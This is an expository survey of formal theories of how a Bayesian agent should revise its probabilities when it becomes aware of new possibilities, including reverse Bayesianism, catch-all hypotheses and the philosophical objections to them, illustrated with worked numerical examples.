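A patient who follows the original theory is always certain that his list of consequences is complete, even after he has had to add liver damage to it, and no matter how often such surprises have happened. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø remove this certainty by adding a consequence that means "none of the above". They build the states as before. With two medicines that may each work, fail or do something unknown, there are nine states. The patient can fully describe four of them, and the other five include at least one unknown effect.

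Karni and Vierø model preferences about consequences the agent can't describe by allowing only bets that somebody could settle. A bet can promise "whatever new effect turns up" in a state where one does turn up, but not in a state where every effect is familiar, because nobody could keep that promise. The agent's choices among the allowed bets reveal the probability and utility it assigns to the unknown. The utility is low if the agent fears the unknown and high if the unknown excites it.

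Suppose the patient is sure the old medicine has no unknown effects and thinks it works with probability 0.6. He thinks the new one works with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.2 and does something unknown with probability 0.1. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and the unknown effect *u*, the old medicine is worth 0.6 and the new one 0.7 + 0.1*u*. If *u* is below −1, he takes the old medicine, even though he would rather bet on the new one working. An observer can infer from these two choices that he suspects his list of effects is incomplete. If he thought the medicines could only work or fail, taking a medicine would succeed in exactly the states where a bet on it did, so he would rank the medicines and the bets the same way.

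When the patient then discovers liver damage, the probabilities of the four states he could already describe must keep the same ratios to one another. So must the probabilities of the five states with something unknown in them. Each of those five now splits according to whether the unknown effect was liver damage or something still undiscovered. The ratio between the two groups can change, and so can the probability of further surprises. Suppose he began with 0.8 on the four describable states and 0.2 on the other five, and now gives 0.1 to the newly describable states involving liver damage.

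| Sense of ignorance | Old describable states | Liver damage, nothing unknown | Something still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.80 | none | 0.20 |
| Shrinks | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Stays the same | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Grows | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Charting an unknown coast can reasonably reduce explorers' sense of how much remains unknown. Karni and Vierø think the discovery of the structure of DNA increased that sense in biology, because it answered some questions and opened up many more. If the sense of ignorance stays the same or grows, the probability of the new states must come from the old describable ones. If it shrinks, the old states may gain, lose or keep their probability. In Schipper's urn they kept it, because green's share came from "a new colour". The original theory is the special case in which the last column always contains zero. *An intertemporal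 model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the framework to decisions over long periods.

### Discoveries that rule out old states

The original theory also assumes that every state the agent considered possible before a discovery remains possible afterwards. But a discovery often rules out old states too, as when Tada's householder realised that an intruder always makes the dog bark. In their paper with Valenzuela-Stookey, Karni and Vierø apply the ratio rule only to states the agent considers possible both before and after the discovery.

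In one example, an injured athlete is considering a painkiller. He is sure that without it he will be ready to compete next year but not next month. With it, he thinks there is an even chance that he will be ready next month, and otherwise he will be ready next year. Then he discovers that the drug is highly addictive. Taking it would mean rehabilitation, so he couldn't compete next month and might never compete again. The discovery adds the state "never with the drug, next year without it" and eliminates the state in which the drug gets him back within a month. Only one of his two original states survives, so the rule has no ratio of probabilities to preserve and puts no constraint on his new beliefs.

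The athlete could instead add the new state first and then conditionalize on the drug's not working within a month. He could end up with the same probabilities either way. But if he has to decide whether to take the drug after the first step and before the second, he still thinks it might get him back next month, and he may take it.

The generalised rule fits more cases than the original but is less restrictive. The theorem doesn't limit how many old states a discovery may eliminate, so an agent could eliminate nearly all of them, in effect replacing its model, and still comply with the rule. Karni and Vierø deliberately leave out the theory that leads an agent to eliminate states. They note that some people think modern genetics refuted Lamarck's idea that organisms pass on characteristics acquired during life, while others find the two compatible.

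Francetich and Schipper's *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) uses the restricted rule in a theory of contracts. A buyer, such as a homeowner hiring a builder, knows of only some of the costs that a seller might have. If she is unaware of the higher ones, sellers with those costs will tell her about them, because otherwise she won't offer a contract worth accepting. With three cost levels, the two cheaper sellers also want her to know, since they look better next to a more expensive one. With more levels, some cheaper sellers may lose by telling her. Being told is therefore evidence about the seller's costs, so she rules out any cost level at which a seller would have kept quiet and applies reverse Bayesianism to the rest. If she is unaware only of *lower* costs, no seller tells her, so she remains unaware of them.

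### Evidence in terms the agent lacked

The builder's customer learns a new concept together with evidence about costs she already knew about. Sometimes the evidence itself involves the new concept. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, gives the example of a patient who knows that he has disease A, B or C, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that researchers have found two variants of C, and that his tests rule out the second. The patient has learned that he has A, B or the first variant of C, but he can't conditionalize on this because he had never given it a probability.

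Piermont's rule, *extended Bayesianism*, has two stages. The patient first extends his prior to the finer possibilities without changing the probability of any old event, and then he conditionalizes. If he divides C's 1/4 equally between its variants, each gets 1/8. Ruling out the second variant leaves a total probability of 7/8, and dividing by that gives A 4/7, B 2/7 and C 1/7. The ratio of A to B is still two to one. With a different division of C, his new probability for A could be anywhere from 1/2 (if he thought the second variant had no chance) to 2/3 (if he thought nearly all cases of C were that variant). It couldn't fall below 1/2, because the evidence counts against C alone.

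Piermont shows that an agent follows this rule exactly when its bets meet a simple condition. If the agent preferred betting on F to betting on E, and the news reverses that preference, then F must have contained some possibility that the agent took seriously and that the news has ruled out. When the news introduces no new concepts, this condition is equivalent to ordinary conditionalization, so Piermont can claim that the rule extends Bayesianism without adding anything to it.

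The constraint can disappear altogether. Suppose all three diseases turn out to have two variants, and the doctor has ruled out the second variant of each. The evidence now rules out part of every event the patient had considered. If he thinks the first variant accounts for 1 per cent of cases of A, half of B and 99 per cent of C, then A drops from 50 per cent to just over 1 per cent, and C rises from 25 to 66 per cent. With other divisions he could have reached almost any result, except that whatever had probability zero must stay at zero. Piermont calls this kind of evidence a paradigm shift. The patient has kept his prior and conditionalized correctly, but an observer who saw only his old and new probabilities for the three diseases couldn't tell him from someone who had discarded his prior.

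### Working out what a new term refers to

Piermont's patient knows where the new concepts belong because the doctor tells him they are variants of C. An agent that hears an unfamiliar term without an explanation has to work this out. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) models an agent that knows there may be things it has no concept of and represents them with placeholders called *shadow propositions*. When the agent hears a new term, it has to decide which placeholder the term belongs to.

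In a medical version of their simplest example, a patient believes that his blood test covered two conditions he can't name, and that he has exactly one of them. He then hears the word "anaemia". If he gives probability 0.7 to the word naming the condition he has, he now believes with probability 0.7 that he is anaemic. Learning the word has given him a new uncertainty that he couldn't have expressed before.

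Learning a word can also change beliefs about familiar matters. Halpern and Piermont imagine someone who watches another person act strangely and concludes that the other is irrational. Suppose the observer gives probability 0.9 to being aware of every relevant consideration, in which case the behaviour can only be irrational. If he is missing something, there is an even chance that the other person has a good reason. The probability of irrationality is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The observer then hears of a consideration that had never occurred to him, without learning whether it applies. This rules out the case in which he was missing nothing, so the probability of irrationality falls to 0.5.

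He was already familiar with both "rational" and "irrational", yet his odds between them went from 19 to 1 against rationality to even. Reverse Bayesianism forbids such a change in the odds between familiar possibilities, and Halpern and Piermont conclude that it is unsuitable for many agents that reflect on their own ignorance. The agent in their theory conditionalizes on the fact that it had lacked at least as many concepts as it has just acquired. If it had given that fact probability zero, their theory does not constrain its new beliefs.

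They apply the theory to restaurants that receive hygiene grades from A to F. Economists have argued that every restaurant except perhaps the worst will display its grade. An A restaurant will, so customers assume that a restaurant with no grade in the window has a B at best. The B restaurants then display theirs to avoid being taken for a C, and so on down. But customers who have never heard of the grades infer nothing from a window without one. If they would take a B for the lower of two possible grades, a restaurant with a B is better off hiding it, even though a B is above average.

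### Carving new hypotheses out of a reserve

Philosophers of science have mostly approached the problem through the catch-all, a hypothesis that holds probability in reserve for hypotheses nobody has proposed yet. When somebody proposes one, the agent takes its prior from the catch-all and leaves the ratios among the old hypotheses unchanged. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) develops this proposal, which goes back to Abner Shimony in 1970, under the name *open-minded Bayesianism*.

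In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella, assuming that the test strips are perfect. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five dishes test positive, and it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

The probability of five positives is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, if the kitchen is careful, 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if it is careless, and 1 if the strips are contaminated. Suppose she gives contamination a prior probability of 1 per cent and splits the rest equally between the other two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives contamination a probability of about 98 per cent. "Careless" is still 3.2 million times as probable as "careful", as it was before she thought of the strips.

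The example also bears on a puzzle that the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Scientists often count old observations as evidence for a new theory, but a Bayesian who has already updated on an observation can't use it again. The inspector can still use her five results because she gives contamination a prior as though she had thought of it before the meal, and then updates that prior on the results.

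The difficulty is deciding how much probability to put in the reserve. The philosopher John Earman objected that later theories would get smaller and smaller priors as the reserve shrank. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this problem in one version of their theory by representing the reserve with a symbol, τ, instead of a number. A hypothesis with probability 0.5 among those already formulated then has an overall probability of 0.5 × (1 − τ). In a second version, they drop the reserve and state only probabilities conditional on the hypotheses formulated so far. The agent can then give a new hypothesis any probability and scale down the others.

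In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) doubt that the symbol τ helps. If τ stands for a definite but unknown number, that number limits how much probability the agent can take out. If it doesn't stand for a number, it's unclear whether there is a limit.

### Whether an open-minded agent finds the truth

This limit matters for one of the main arguments for being a Bayesian. If a standard Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the true one, then with probability 1 its predictions eventually match those of the true hypothesis, at least when the list is finite or countable. Ideally, an open-minded agent would have the same guarantee once somebody proposes the true hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that none of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions of open-minded Bayesianism provides it.

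The trouble comes from an endless supply of hypotheses tailored to past data. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent's list already includes that hypothesis. After twenty tosses, somebody proposes that this exact sequence was bound to happen and that the next toss is bound to be heads. The new hypothesis gives the past tosses probability 1, while the true one gives them about one in a million. Even with a prior of 1 per cent, the new hypothesis ends up more than 10,000 times as probable as the true one. If the next toss is tails, the new hypothesis is refuted, but somebody can propose another that fits all twenty-one tosses. This can continue for ever, with the agent confident in each new hypothesis and often wrong about the next toss. Smaller priors for later hypotheses won't prevent this by themselves, because the advantage of fitting the past doubles with every toss, and the proposer can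 wait longer between proposals.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is a *forward-looking* agent. It limits the priors of new hypotheses, as a reserve with a definite size would. It also treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent itself did, so fitting old data doesn't raise the hypothesis's probability, and only later predictions can. Under these two conditions, the agent's predictions converge on those of the true hypothesis once it has been added. The proof doesn't cover where new hypotheses come from or when the agent should look for one.

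The forward-looking approach gives up the reasoning that made the food inspector's example attractive. If she were forward-looking, she would start contamination at 1 per cent and not raise it for the five positive tests she already had. Each further positive would multiply the odds of contamination relative to "careless" by 5, so she would need three more positives before she thought contamination more likely than not. That is too cautious for one sensible hypothesis with an obvious physical mechanism, though it would be wise if her colleagues kept inventing explanations to fit whatever she had just found.

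## Arguments over whether old probabilities should survive new states

Karni and Vierø proved that an agent who satisfies their axioms keeps the old probability ratios when its awareness grows, but the proof doesn't show that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms. Philosophers have argued about this mostly through examples, and several think a new idea can give an agent good reason to change the old ratios.

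### Bradley's case for keeping the ratios

Richard Bradley defends the ratio rule in his 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) reject his conclusion in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* but explain his reasoning. An agent that conditionalizes on *E* keeps all its probabilities conditional on *E* the same. This property, called *rigidity*, makes conditionalization conservative, because the agent changes only the beliefs that the evidence bears on. Bradley extends rigidity to awareness growth by replacing *E* with the proposition that one of the possibilities the agent had already thought of is true. Conditional on that proposition, the agent's new probabilities should equal its old ones.

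*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) works through Bradley's example of tomorrow's weather. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.4 to "rainy and cold" and 0.1 to "snowy and cold", then realises that it might be misty instead. Bradley holds that "rainy and cold" should remain four times as probable as "snowy and cold", whatever probability mist gets. If the agent instead realises that the air might or might not be humid, each old possibility splits in two, and the probabilities of the two parts should add up to the original. His reason is that having used categories that were too coarse "does not give one any reason to change one's attitude" to those categories.

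This is convincing for mist, which seems to have no bearing on whether rain is likelier than snow. Humidity is a weaker example, because someone who thinks about it for the first time may connect it with rain and then have a reason to think rain more likely than before.

### Two cases with the same structure

In Mahtani's first counterexample, a guest at Bob's flat hears someone singing in the shower. The guest knows that Bob is a tenant and shares the flat with his landlord. She gives probability 0.5 to each of them being the singer. She also gives 0.5 to "a tenant is singing", since Bob is the only tenant she has thought of. Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant.

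In the second, someone is about to watch the toss of a ten-pence coin she knows is fair. She believes the tails side always shows a lion, so she gives heads, tails and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then she realises that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead.

Mahtani does not specify the probability of the new possibility. The table sets it at 0.2 in both cases and shows what she thinks a reasonable person would believe.

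| Singer | Before | After | Coin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Another tenant | none | 0.2 | Stonehenge | none | 0.2 |
| Any tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | Any tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the flat example, the ratio of the landlord's probability to Bob's should stay at 1:1, because the thought of another tenant doesn't favour either of them. The ratio of landlord to tenant should change from 1:1 to 2:3, because there is now a second way for the singer to be a tenant. In the coin example, by contrast, heads and tails should remain equally likely, because the coin is fair whatever picture it carries, and the ratio of heads to lion should change from 1:1 to 5:3.

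If the ratio rule covers every pair of old propositions, the guest can't reach the beliefs in the table. "Bob" and "a tenant" started out equally probable, so they must stay equally probable, which leaves a probability of zero for another tenant. Another tenant still gets zero if the rule covers only propositions that exclude each other, because landlord and tenant must stay equal at 0.5 each, and landlord and Bob must stay equal too. The same reasoning gives Stonehenge a probability of zero.

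Steele and Stefánsson had suggested a different restriction in an earlier manuscript. The rule would apply to two old propositions only if the new possibility rules out both of them, or if supposing it true leaves their ratio unchanged. This gives the right answer in the flat example. Another tenant's singing would rule out both the landlord and Bob, so their ratio is fixed, while the ratio of landlord to tenant can change. But Stonehenge also rules out both heads and the lion, so those two would have to stay equally probable. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads must fall to 0.4, although the person knows that the coin is fair. The two cases have the same logical structure and starting probabilities, so Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction could give the right answer in both.

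She argues against Bradley's version of the rule, which covers propositions in general. Karni and Vierø's theorem covers only mutually exclusive states, but it avoids the difficulty only because the modeller has already chosen those states. The rule gives the right answer in both examples if the modeller treats the second tenant as an expansion of {landlord, Bob} and Stonehenge as a refinement of {heads, tails}. But if the modeller lists the coin's states as {heads, lion} and adds Stonehenge, the rule wrongly lowers the probability of heads to 0.4. The old probabilities don't indicate which description to use.

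Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose the singer shouts from the shower that she and Bob are both tenants and have rights. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal housing would be mildly surprised, while a close friend who had often stayed in what seemed a cosy flat for two would be astonished. Their reactions differ even though neither had thought of another tenant, so Mahtani infers that they already had different dispositions towards the idea. She suggests that these dispositions also determine which ratio should change. If they amount to probabilities, and some evidence prompted the new thought, ordinary conditionalization can explain the whole change.

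Mahtani accepts that this would mean many standard examples of unawareness aren't examples of it. She sets aside radically new concepts, so her account doesn't cover cases like bacteria before Koch. The two guests could also differ because each applies what they consciously know, such as how many bedrooms the flat has, to the new possibility once it comes up. On either explanation, the guest needs more than her old probabilities to work out the new ones.

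### New ideas that favour one old possibility

Mahtani's cases depend on propositions that seemed equivalent but turned out not to be. Steele and Stefánsson give three other cases, in which the new idea is relevant to an old question. They describe these cases without numbers, so the probabilities in the table are illustrative.

| New idea | Old alternatives | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special relativity | Measured speed of light is constant / varies with the observer's motion | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.4 / 0.6 |
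| Surprise party | Partner and best friend are having an affair / are warm friends | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.6 |
| Difficulty of a film's language | Thriller / comedy | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.62 / 0.38 |

Nineteenth-century physicists had not conceived of special relativity, which implies that the measured speed of light is the same for every observer. Suppose a physicist who hears of the theory gives it a probability of 1/3 and divides the other 2/3 among the older theories in the same proportions as before. The probability of a constant speed then rises from 0.1 to 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.4, and its ratio to the probability of a varying speed rises from 1/9 to 2/3. Of the three cases, this one fits the history least well, because physicists accepted relativity partly on evidence and not just because they heard of it.

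In the second case, a man whose partner said she was working late sees her enter his best friend's house. He gives an affair a probability of 0.8 and a casual visit between warm friends 0.2. Another friend then suggests that the two may have been planning his birthday party. If he gives the party a probability of 0.5, the affair falls to 0.4 and the casual visit to 0.1, so their ratio is still four to one. But warm friends also plan parties, so the probability of "warm friends" rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and its ratio to the probability of "affair" should change.

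The third case is a refinement. A cinema-goer knows that tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. She then realises that the language could be easy or difficult. She thinks easy language is likely, say with probability 0.8, because the cinema's owner is simple-minded. She also associates easy language with thrillers. If 70 per cent of films in easy language are thrillers, and 30 per cent of films in difficult language are, her probability of a thriller is now 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

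Bradley's underlying principle survives the first two cases. If the new probabilities are conditional on one of the old theories or explanations being right, a constant speed of light still has probability 0.1 and an affair still has 0.8. Steele and Stefánsson call this principle *Awareness Rigidity*. In symbols, for any old proposition *A*,

$$P_{\text{new}}(A\mid T^{*})=P_{\text{old}}(A)$$

where *T*\* is the proposition that covered everything the agent used to think possible. In a refinement *T*\* still covers everything, so all the old probabilities have to stay the same, and the thriller has to stay at 0.5. The cinema case is therefore a counterexample to Awareness Rigidity too. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational agent can violate it in an expansion.

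One objection is that the cinema-goer is only correcting sloppy reasoning, since she knew about the owner all along and should already have expected a thriller. The reply is that she couldn't have drawn this conclusion without the idea of language difficulty, which connects what she knew about the owner to the thriller. Another objection is that the change happens in two steps: her awareness grows first, with the ratios intact, and she then learns something that changes them. The reply is that this division is ad hoc, because she receives no new information at the second step.

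The two-step account is more defensible than they allow. Suppose she had thought of language difficulty before she knew anything about the owner, and had considered easy and difficult language equally likely. She would then have given thrillers a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. Learning about the owner would have raised easy language to 0.8 and thrillers to 0.62. So the second step could apply old evidence to a new distinction, as the food inspector did when she applied her five old test results to the new idea of contaminated strips. On this account, she should preserve the ratios she had before she got the relevant evidence, which may differ from the ratios she has now. A defender of reverse Bayesianism could accept that, but it is a weaker rule, and anyone following it has to remember which evidence led to which belief.

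### Whether anything carries over

Steele and Stefánsson explain their counterexamples by describing awareness growth as replacing the old state space with an entirely new one. In their formal model, an agent has a list of basic propositions, such as "the film is French" and "the film is a thriller". A possibility assigns true or false to every proposition on the list. The cinema-goer starts with four basic propositions and, once she has excluded contradictory combinations, four possibilities. Adding "easy" and "difficult" gives her six basic propositions and eight possibilities. Strictly, the old and new spaces share no members, because each new possibility assigns truth values to six propositions rather than four.

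"French thriller" was one possibility and now covers two, and the owner's character makes one much more likely than the other. Any existing proposition can gain new connections of this kind. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no clear line separates the beliefs a new idea affects from those it doesn't, so there is no general sense in which an agent could change only the affected ones.

If they are right, accommodation and paradigm change would also differ only in degree. An agent that gets a new state space with every new concept needs a reason to carry over each old probability ratio. The change is accommodation if the new idea is irrelevant to most of the old comparisons, and paradigm change if it matters to nearly all of them. The agent couldn't tell which one it was making until it had worked out what the new idea implied.

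The formal point alone does not show that any probability should change. When Karni and Vierø's patient hears of a third medicine, his refined states are all new too, but each group of them still corresponds to exactly one old state, as a group of small squares on a detailed map covers one large square on a coarser map. Steele and Stefánsson's argument rests mostly on their examples, and they grant that keeping the ratios is reasonable whenever the new idea is irrelevant to the comparison.

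In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) divides awareness growth into two stages and thinks the debate has skipped the first. In that stage, *awareness revision*, the agent works out which propositions it now distinguishes and which of them correspond to old ones. It assigns probabilities only in the second stage, *belief extension*. Mahtani's guest, for example, had treated "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" as interchangeable, and she has to decide how the two relate to her old beliefs before she can preserve any ratio. Roussos reformulates reverse Bayesianism to take the result of the first stage as input, which allows it to handle cases like Mahtani's.

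His formal model leaves the agent free to choose how to match old propositions with new ones. He proposes that the agent do this conservatively, preserving any earlier reasoning that the new idea has not disturbed, but he spells this out only for a special case. The proposal explains how the flat and the coin can differ, but it moves the hard question to the first stage, where the agent still has to recognise that fairness concerns heads and tails, not the lion. The cinema case would need a separate answer, because there the agent can easily match old propositions with new ones.

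### Whether rationality requires a catch-all

An agent that already has a catch-all for whatever it hasn't thought of can add any new idea by splitting it off from the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson object to building a catch-all into the model as though every rational agent must have one. To define "something else", the agent would seem to need a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones it can describe, and it has no access to such a set. They accept that people do entertain vague propositions of this form, and their model permits them.

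De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that standard Bayesianism already requires a catch-all. Someone who has never heard of short stories might wonder whether a wrapped book they are holding is a novel or a collection of poems. Under standard Bayesianism, an agent that has a probability for a proposition must also have one for its negation. So if this person has a probability for "it is a novel or poems", they must also have one for "it is neither", which is a catch-all because other kinds of book are possible. The argument doesn't depend on whether the person will ever hear of short stories.

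Suppose someone assigns 0.5 to a novel, 0.3 to poems and 0.2 to something else. When they learn about short stories, they might divide the 0.2 into 0.12 for short stories and 0.08 for something else. De Canson regards this as the same kind of change as dividing "poems" into verse and prose poems. In both cases, the person learns to distinguish possibilities they had grouped together. Expansion is then no longer a separate kind of awareness growth, which makes the theory simpler.

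Mahtani's cases also look less puzzling this way. If the guest had reserved 0.2 for a tenant she had not thought of, "a tenant is singing" would never have been equivalent to "Bob is singing", and her probabilities would have matched the "after" column from the start. In the coin case, the reserve would have been part of the probability of tails. No ratio would have to change in either case. But an agent has to divide its reserve correctly before it knows what the new idea will be.

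Several philosophers object that an agent has no principled way to assign a probability to a catch-all, because the agent doesn't know what it contains. De Canson answers that an agent can know a lot about a proposition without knowing its content. If the giver of the book loves experimental literature, "neither a novel nor poems" may be easy to judge and very probable. A physicist impressed by how many past theories have failed can be confident that nobody has formulated the true theory. Ordinary propositions can also be obscure. Someone with no physics training who hears that the candidates are supersymmetry, quantum gravity or something else understands none of the three.

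In *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Romanovskiy (2022) argues that the catch-all is a special case after all. A layperson may not understand the Standard Model of particle physics, but somebody does, whereas nobody knows what the next theory will be. He compares the catch-all to a container of names, where we don't know the container's size, how many names it holds, what they are or what they stand for. Scientists judge an untested theory partly by its simplicity and scope, which he argues they can't do for a theory without content. The philosopher Patrick Maher had suggested that one might still think the next theory is unlikely to be simpler than the existing ones. Romanovskiy answers that people measure simplicity in different ways. For an equation, it might mean the number of unknown terms or the highest power, and neither measure can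 be applied without the equation.

Romanovskiy therefore prefers Wenmackers and Romeijn's version, which gives the catch-all no definite probability. He also examines the two existing arguments that rationality always requires a catch-all and concludes that both fail, so an agent may include one but need not. De Canson's examples show that we can estimate the probabilities of some catch-alls, and Romanovskiy's show that we can't for others. Together, these examples support allowing catch-alls but not requiring a probability for each. De Canson can insist on that requirement only to someone who already accepts standard Bayesianism, though that is the position she set out to defend.

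De Canson discusses one further limit herself. A person who is convinced that novels and poems are the only possible kinds of book has no catch-all to divide. She treats this as an instance of an older problem, which is that Bayesianism expects agents to recognise every necessary truth and real people don't. That is a fair reply to critics who see awareness growth as a new reason to reject Bayesianism, but it doesn't help that person. An agent that takes red and blue to be the only possible colours is in the same position when it draws a green ball from the urn.

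### Extending the standard arguments

Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, relies less on intuitions about cases. He takes six existing arguments that an agent should conditionalize on new evidence and works out what each one implies when the agent gets a new idea instead. Three are about bets and other decisions, and three are about the accuracy of the agent's probabilities. The six arguments do not all support the same rule for awareness growth.

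| What the argument assesses | Rule for refinement | Rule for expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for updating, by how well the old prior expects them to turn out | Anything Goes | Anything Goes |
| The prior and the plan together, for a guaranteed loss | Weak Reflection Principle | Weak Reflection Principle |
| New probabilities, by how well the old prior expects them to turn out | Conservatism | Anything Goes |

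Peter Brown gave a practical version of the first kind of argument, and Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave a version about accuracy. An agent that expects evidence can plan a response to each thing it might learn, and the plan with the best expected result is to conditionalize. Nobody can consciously plan how to respond to a particular new idea, because making the plan requires already having the idea. Pettigrew thinks that dispositions can replace plans. But to calculate the expected result of either, the agent also needs to know which new idea it would have in each state, and the old states don't specify this. The calculation therefore fails, and the argument doesn't constrain the new probabilities.

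A theorist could fill the gap by extending the agent's prior to cover the new ideas. The argument would then yield *Conservatism*, the rule that the agent should keep all its old probabilities. Pettigrew rejects this move as circular because it assumes that only extensions of the old prior can legitimately be used to judge the new probabilities.

The second kind of argument comes from David Lewis, with an accuracy version from R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew. It yields the *Weak Reflection Principle*, which requires the agent's prior to be a weighted average of the probabilities it might adopt later. Suppose someone gives 0.5 to "Jan is on the left", but every new idea he might have would raise this to 0.6 or more. He sells a bookmaker, for £50, a ticket that pays £100 if Jan is on the left. Later he buys it back for £60, so he loses £10 whatever Jan's politics are.

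The principle still permits very odd behaviour. Suppose he would lower his probability for "left" to 5/12 on realising that the left includes both socialists and communists, and raise it to 7/12 on realising that the right includes both social and fiscal conservatives. Neither change makes much sense, but the principle allows both because they average to 1/2. It also puts no limit on a single actual change, because a theorist can always imagine another idea that would have moved the agent in the opposite direction. Pettigrew calls it "slightly toothless". Stefánsson, drawing on joint work with Steele in a talk listed under *Higher seminar in the philosophy of science*, similarly says that there are hardly any general constraints on how an agent responds when its awareness grows, but "surprisingly strict" ones on how it can expect to respond to growth that it predicts.

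The third kind of argument, which Dmitri Gallow developed for accuracy, uses the old prior to choose the new probabilities directly, without plans. It assumes a measure of accuracy by which any set of probabilities has the best expected score when that same set is used to calculate the expectation. One such measure is the squared distance from the truth (1 or 0). Suppose an agent gives 1/3 each to Jan's being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then hears that there are two kinds of liberal, classical liberals and ordoliberals. By the old prior, leaving "liberal" at 1/3 has an expected error of 0.22, while raising it to 1/2 has an expected error of 0.25. No change is therefore best by the old prior, which is Conservatism. In an expansion, the old prior gives no probability to the new states, so it can't be used to calculate an expected error. The practical version of the argument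 gives the same results.

### When the old prior loses its authority

Pettigrew finds the first two rules too weak and Conservatism too strong. In the example of Jan, he thinks the agent could reasonably assign 1/4 to each of the four positions. This raises the probability of "liberal" from 1/3 to 1/2 and makes it twice as probable as "conservative". The agent had assigned equal probabilities only because it knew nothing about how common each position was, and it would have assigned 1/4 to each from the start if it had known of four positions.

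This depends on counting classical liberals and ordoliberals on the same level as conservatives. Pettigrew defends that by pointing out that political categories have no fixed hierarchy. But if the agent learned of a distinction among conservatives, the same reasoning would give each of five positions 1/5, and "liberal" would fall to 2/5. Its opinion of Jan would depend on how many labels it had heard. The reasoning would clearly be wrong for the coin, where it would give 1/3 each to heads, lion and Stonehenge. The coin's owner has a reason to split her probability evenly between heads and tails, but the agent has no such reason for its three equal shares in Jan's case. A split that rests only on a list of possibilities is more open to revision when the list changes.

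Pettigrew reconciles his example with Gallow's argument by holding that an agent should maximise expected accuracy, calculated with its old prior, only while it still accepts that prior as its view of the world. He assumes that several different priors can be rational given the same evidence. The agent follows the one it happens to have, and rationality doesn't require the agent to keep it. Illness, grief, political upheaval and new ideas can all lead people to step back from their beliefs and reconsider them. His most extreme example is hearing for the first time that the external world might be an illusion.

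Roughly, Pettigrew says, people give up part of a prior when they realise that they would have started with different probabilities if they had known of the new possibility. The effect is usually local. Someone who hears of a new political position may rethink Jan's politics, but not their estimate of how many white rhinos are left. New evidence can have this effect too, but he thinks it does so much less often, because people have usually considered in advance that they might receive the evidence, while they can't have considered a new idea in advance. He therefore concludes that rationality constrains responses to new ideas less often than responses to new evidence.

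Adding a state can also expose a flaw in the old prior. Someone who assigns probability 1/3 each to Jan being liberal, centrist or conservative will pay £1 for a bet on each possibility that returns £3 if it is true. Once they realise that Jan might be a leftist, they can see that the three bets together could lose £3 and could never make a profit. This gives them a reason to assign "leftist" some probability, but not to change the ratios among the other three, since assigning 1/4 to each of the four possibilities would also solve the problem.

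An obvious objection is that this freedom lets people change their minds for no reason. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.4 and later, with no new evidence, 0.6. Their two squared errors add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains. Had they said 0.5 both times, the total would have been 0.50. Pettigrew replies that this would matter to someone choosing both probabilities at the start. Someone who has already held 0.4 can only choose between staying there and moving to 0.6, and neither is certain to be more accurate. This reply answers the charge of inconsistency but gives no reason for the change. Pettigrew accepts this, and says that no norm governs when a prior should keep its authority. His account therefore can't distinguish the man who hears about the surprise party from someone who drops a well-supported belief on a whim, although only the first has learned of something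 that explains what he saw.

Romanovskiy is less willing to give up on a systematic procedure. He agrees that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions, but points out that it changes probabilities only as much as the new possibility requires, which is also why conditionalization is an attractive way to respond to evidence. He would keep reverse Bayesianism in a general procedure for revising probabilities, even in cases where it fails as a strict rule.

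In the most recent reply, a preliminary note from October 2025, Schipper shows how easily his agent with several priors can depart from reverse Bayesianism. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent confident in a prior that gives some proposition a probability of 1/2, and 10 per cent confident in one that gives it 2/3. It acts on the prior it trusts most, so it uses 1/2. Then it becomes aware of a second proposition, which splits each of its states in two, so each prior can be extended in many ways. If the agent spreads its 90 per cent evenly over ten extensions of the first prior, each gets 9 per cent. If it also puts the whole 10 per cent on one extension of the second prior, it now trusts that extension most. The agent therefore switches from 1/2 to 2/3, even though it followed reverse Bayesianism in extending each prior and in dividing its confidence among the extensions. The same can happen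 if it starts out 99 per cent confident in the first prior and spreads that confidence over a hundred extensions.

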